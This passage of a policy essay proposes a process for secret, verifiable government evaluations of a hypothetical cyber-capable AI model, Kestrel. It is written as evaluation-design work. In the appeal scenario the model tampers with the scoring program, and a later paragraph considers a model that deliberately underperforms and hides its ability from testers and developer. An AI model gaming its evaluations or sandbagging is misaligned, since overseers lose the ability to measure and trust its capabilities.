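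An unclassified summary should therefore state how many tasks there were and how evaluators chose them. For Kestrel it might read: "With its filters off, the version we received on 3 March solved 144 of 240 tasks that its developer had not seen (60 per cent; 95 per cent interval 54 to 66). We gave it 2.5 million tokens a task and counted cheating as failure. We chose the tasks at random from a larger private set." An attacker could learn from this that Kestrel is good at hacking, but not how it solved the tasks.

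### One review from start to finish

These methods work better together because each covers something the others don't. If Kestrel's reviewers replaced their ten attempts at one range with 240 independent tasks, the review could run as follows.

1. Officials publish the capability they measure, the 50 per cent threshold, the budget, the rule on cheating and the timetable. They announce that they will retest any model whose interval includes the threshold. NIST publishes criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes.
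2. They release some sample tasks with solutions and scoring code, all built on harmless invented software. Developers can now form some idea of what 50 per cent means.
3. They write 240 secret tasks, and a reserve set for retests.
4. A cleared panel inspects both sets, tries to cheat the scoring code, and publishes an unclassified report on what it examined and what it did not.
5. Officials publish hashes of both sets and of the scoring code.
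6. Kestrel's developer hands over a fixed copy of the model and publishes a hash of that too. Officials run the test while a member of the panel watches.
7. The developer gets the summary and written reasons at once. The public gets the summary when the model is released.
8. The developer can appeal to cleared reviewers who took no part in the test.
9. On a date announced at the start, officials release the retired tasks, except any that contain flaws still unpatched.

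The appeal could change the outcome. Suppose the developer finds evidence in its records that Kestrel tampered with the scoring program in ten of its 144 successes. If the appeal reviewers agree and count those as failures, the score falls to 134 of 240, or 56 per cent, and the lower end of the interval drops to just below 50. Under the published rule, Kestrel would then be retested on the reserve set. The developer could make this argument without seeing the solutions, but it would need its own model's records. Those would contain the secret tasks, so only cleared staff could read them. A small company may have no cleared staff, in which case officials would have to provide a cleared representative to argue on its behalf.

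The panel's limited independence is a more serious weakness, because every member needs a clearance from the government the panel is checking. Most of the experts invited to examine Skipjack declined, and a critic of the NSA might be even less willing to take part or might not get the clearance. It would help if Congress chose some of the members, and if the panel, like the 1993 reviewers, named its members and explained how far they had relied on the agency.

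The design also offers little protection against a model that deliberately does badly. The panel would see an honest test and the hash would match, but the interval, though precise, would understate the model's ability. Officials could ask the developer for its own results and look for large differences, but the model might have hidden its ability from the developer as well.

Officials could also delay the release of old tasks. They might decide, perhaps rightly, that a task still revealed how the NSA works. The panel could then inspect the withheld tasks and report publicly how many there were and whether the reason was sound, but the public would again have to trust the panel. None of these checks binds a developer that skips the review or a department that uses export controls instead.

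Once Kestrel is on sale, outsiders can run it on public tests or on their own private ranges. If the review had found it harmless and three universities then watched it take over their simulated networks, the secret result would look doubtful, whatever the panel had written. If the review had found it dangerous and outsiders then recorded low scores, that would be much weaker evidence against the review, because Kestrel's safeguards might explain them.
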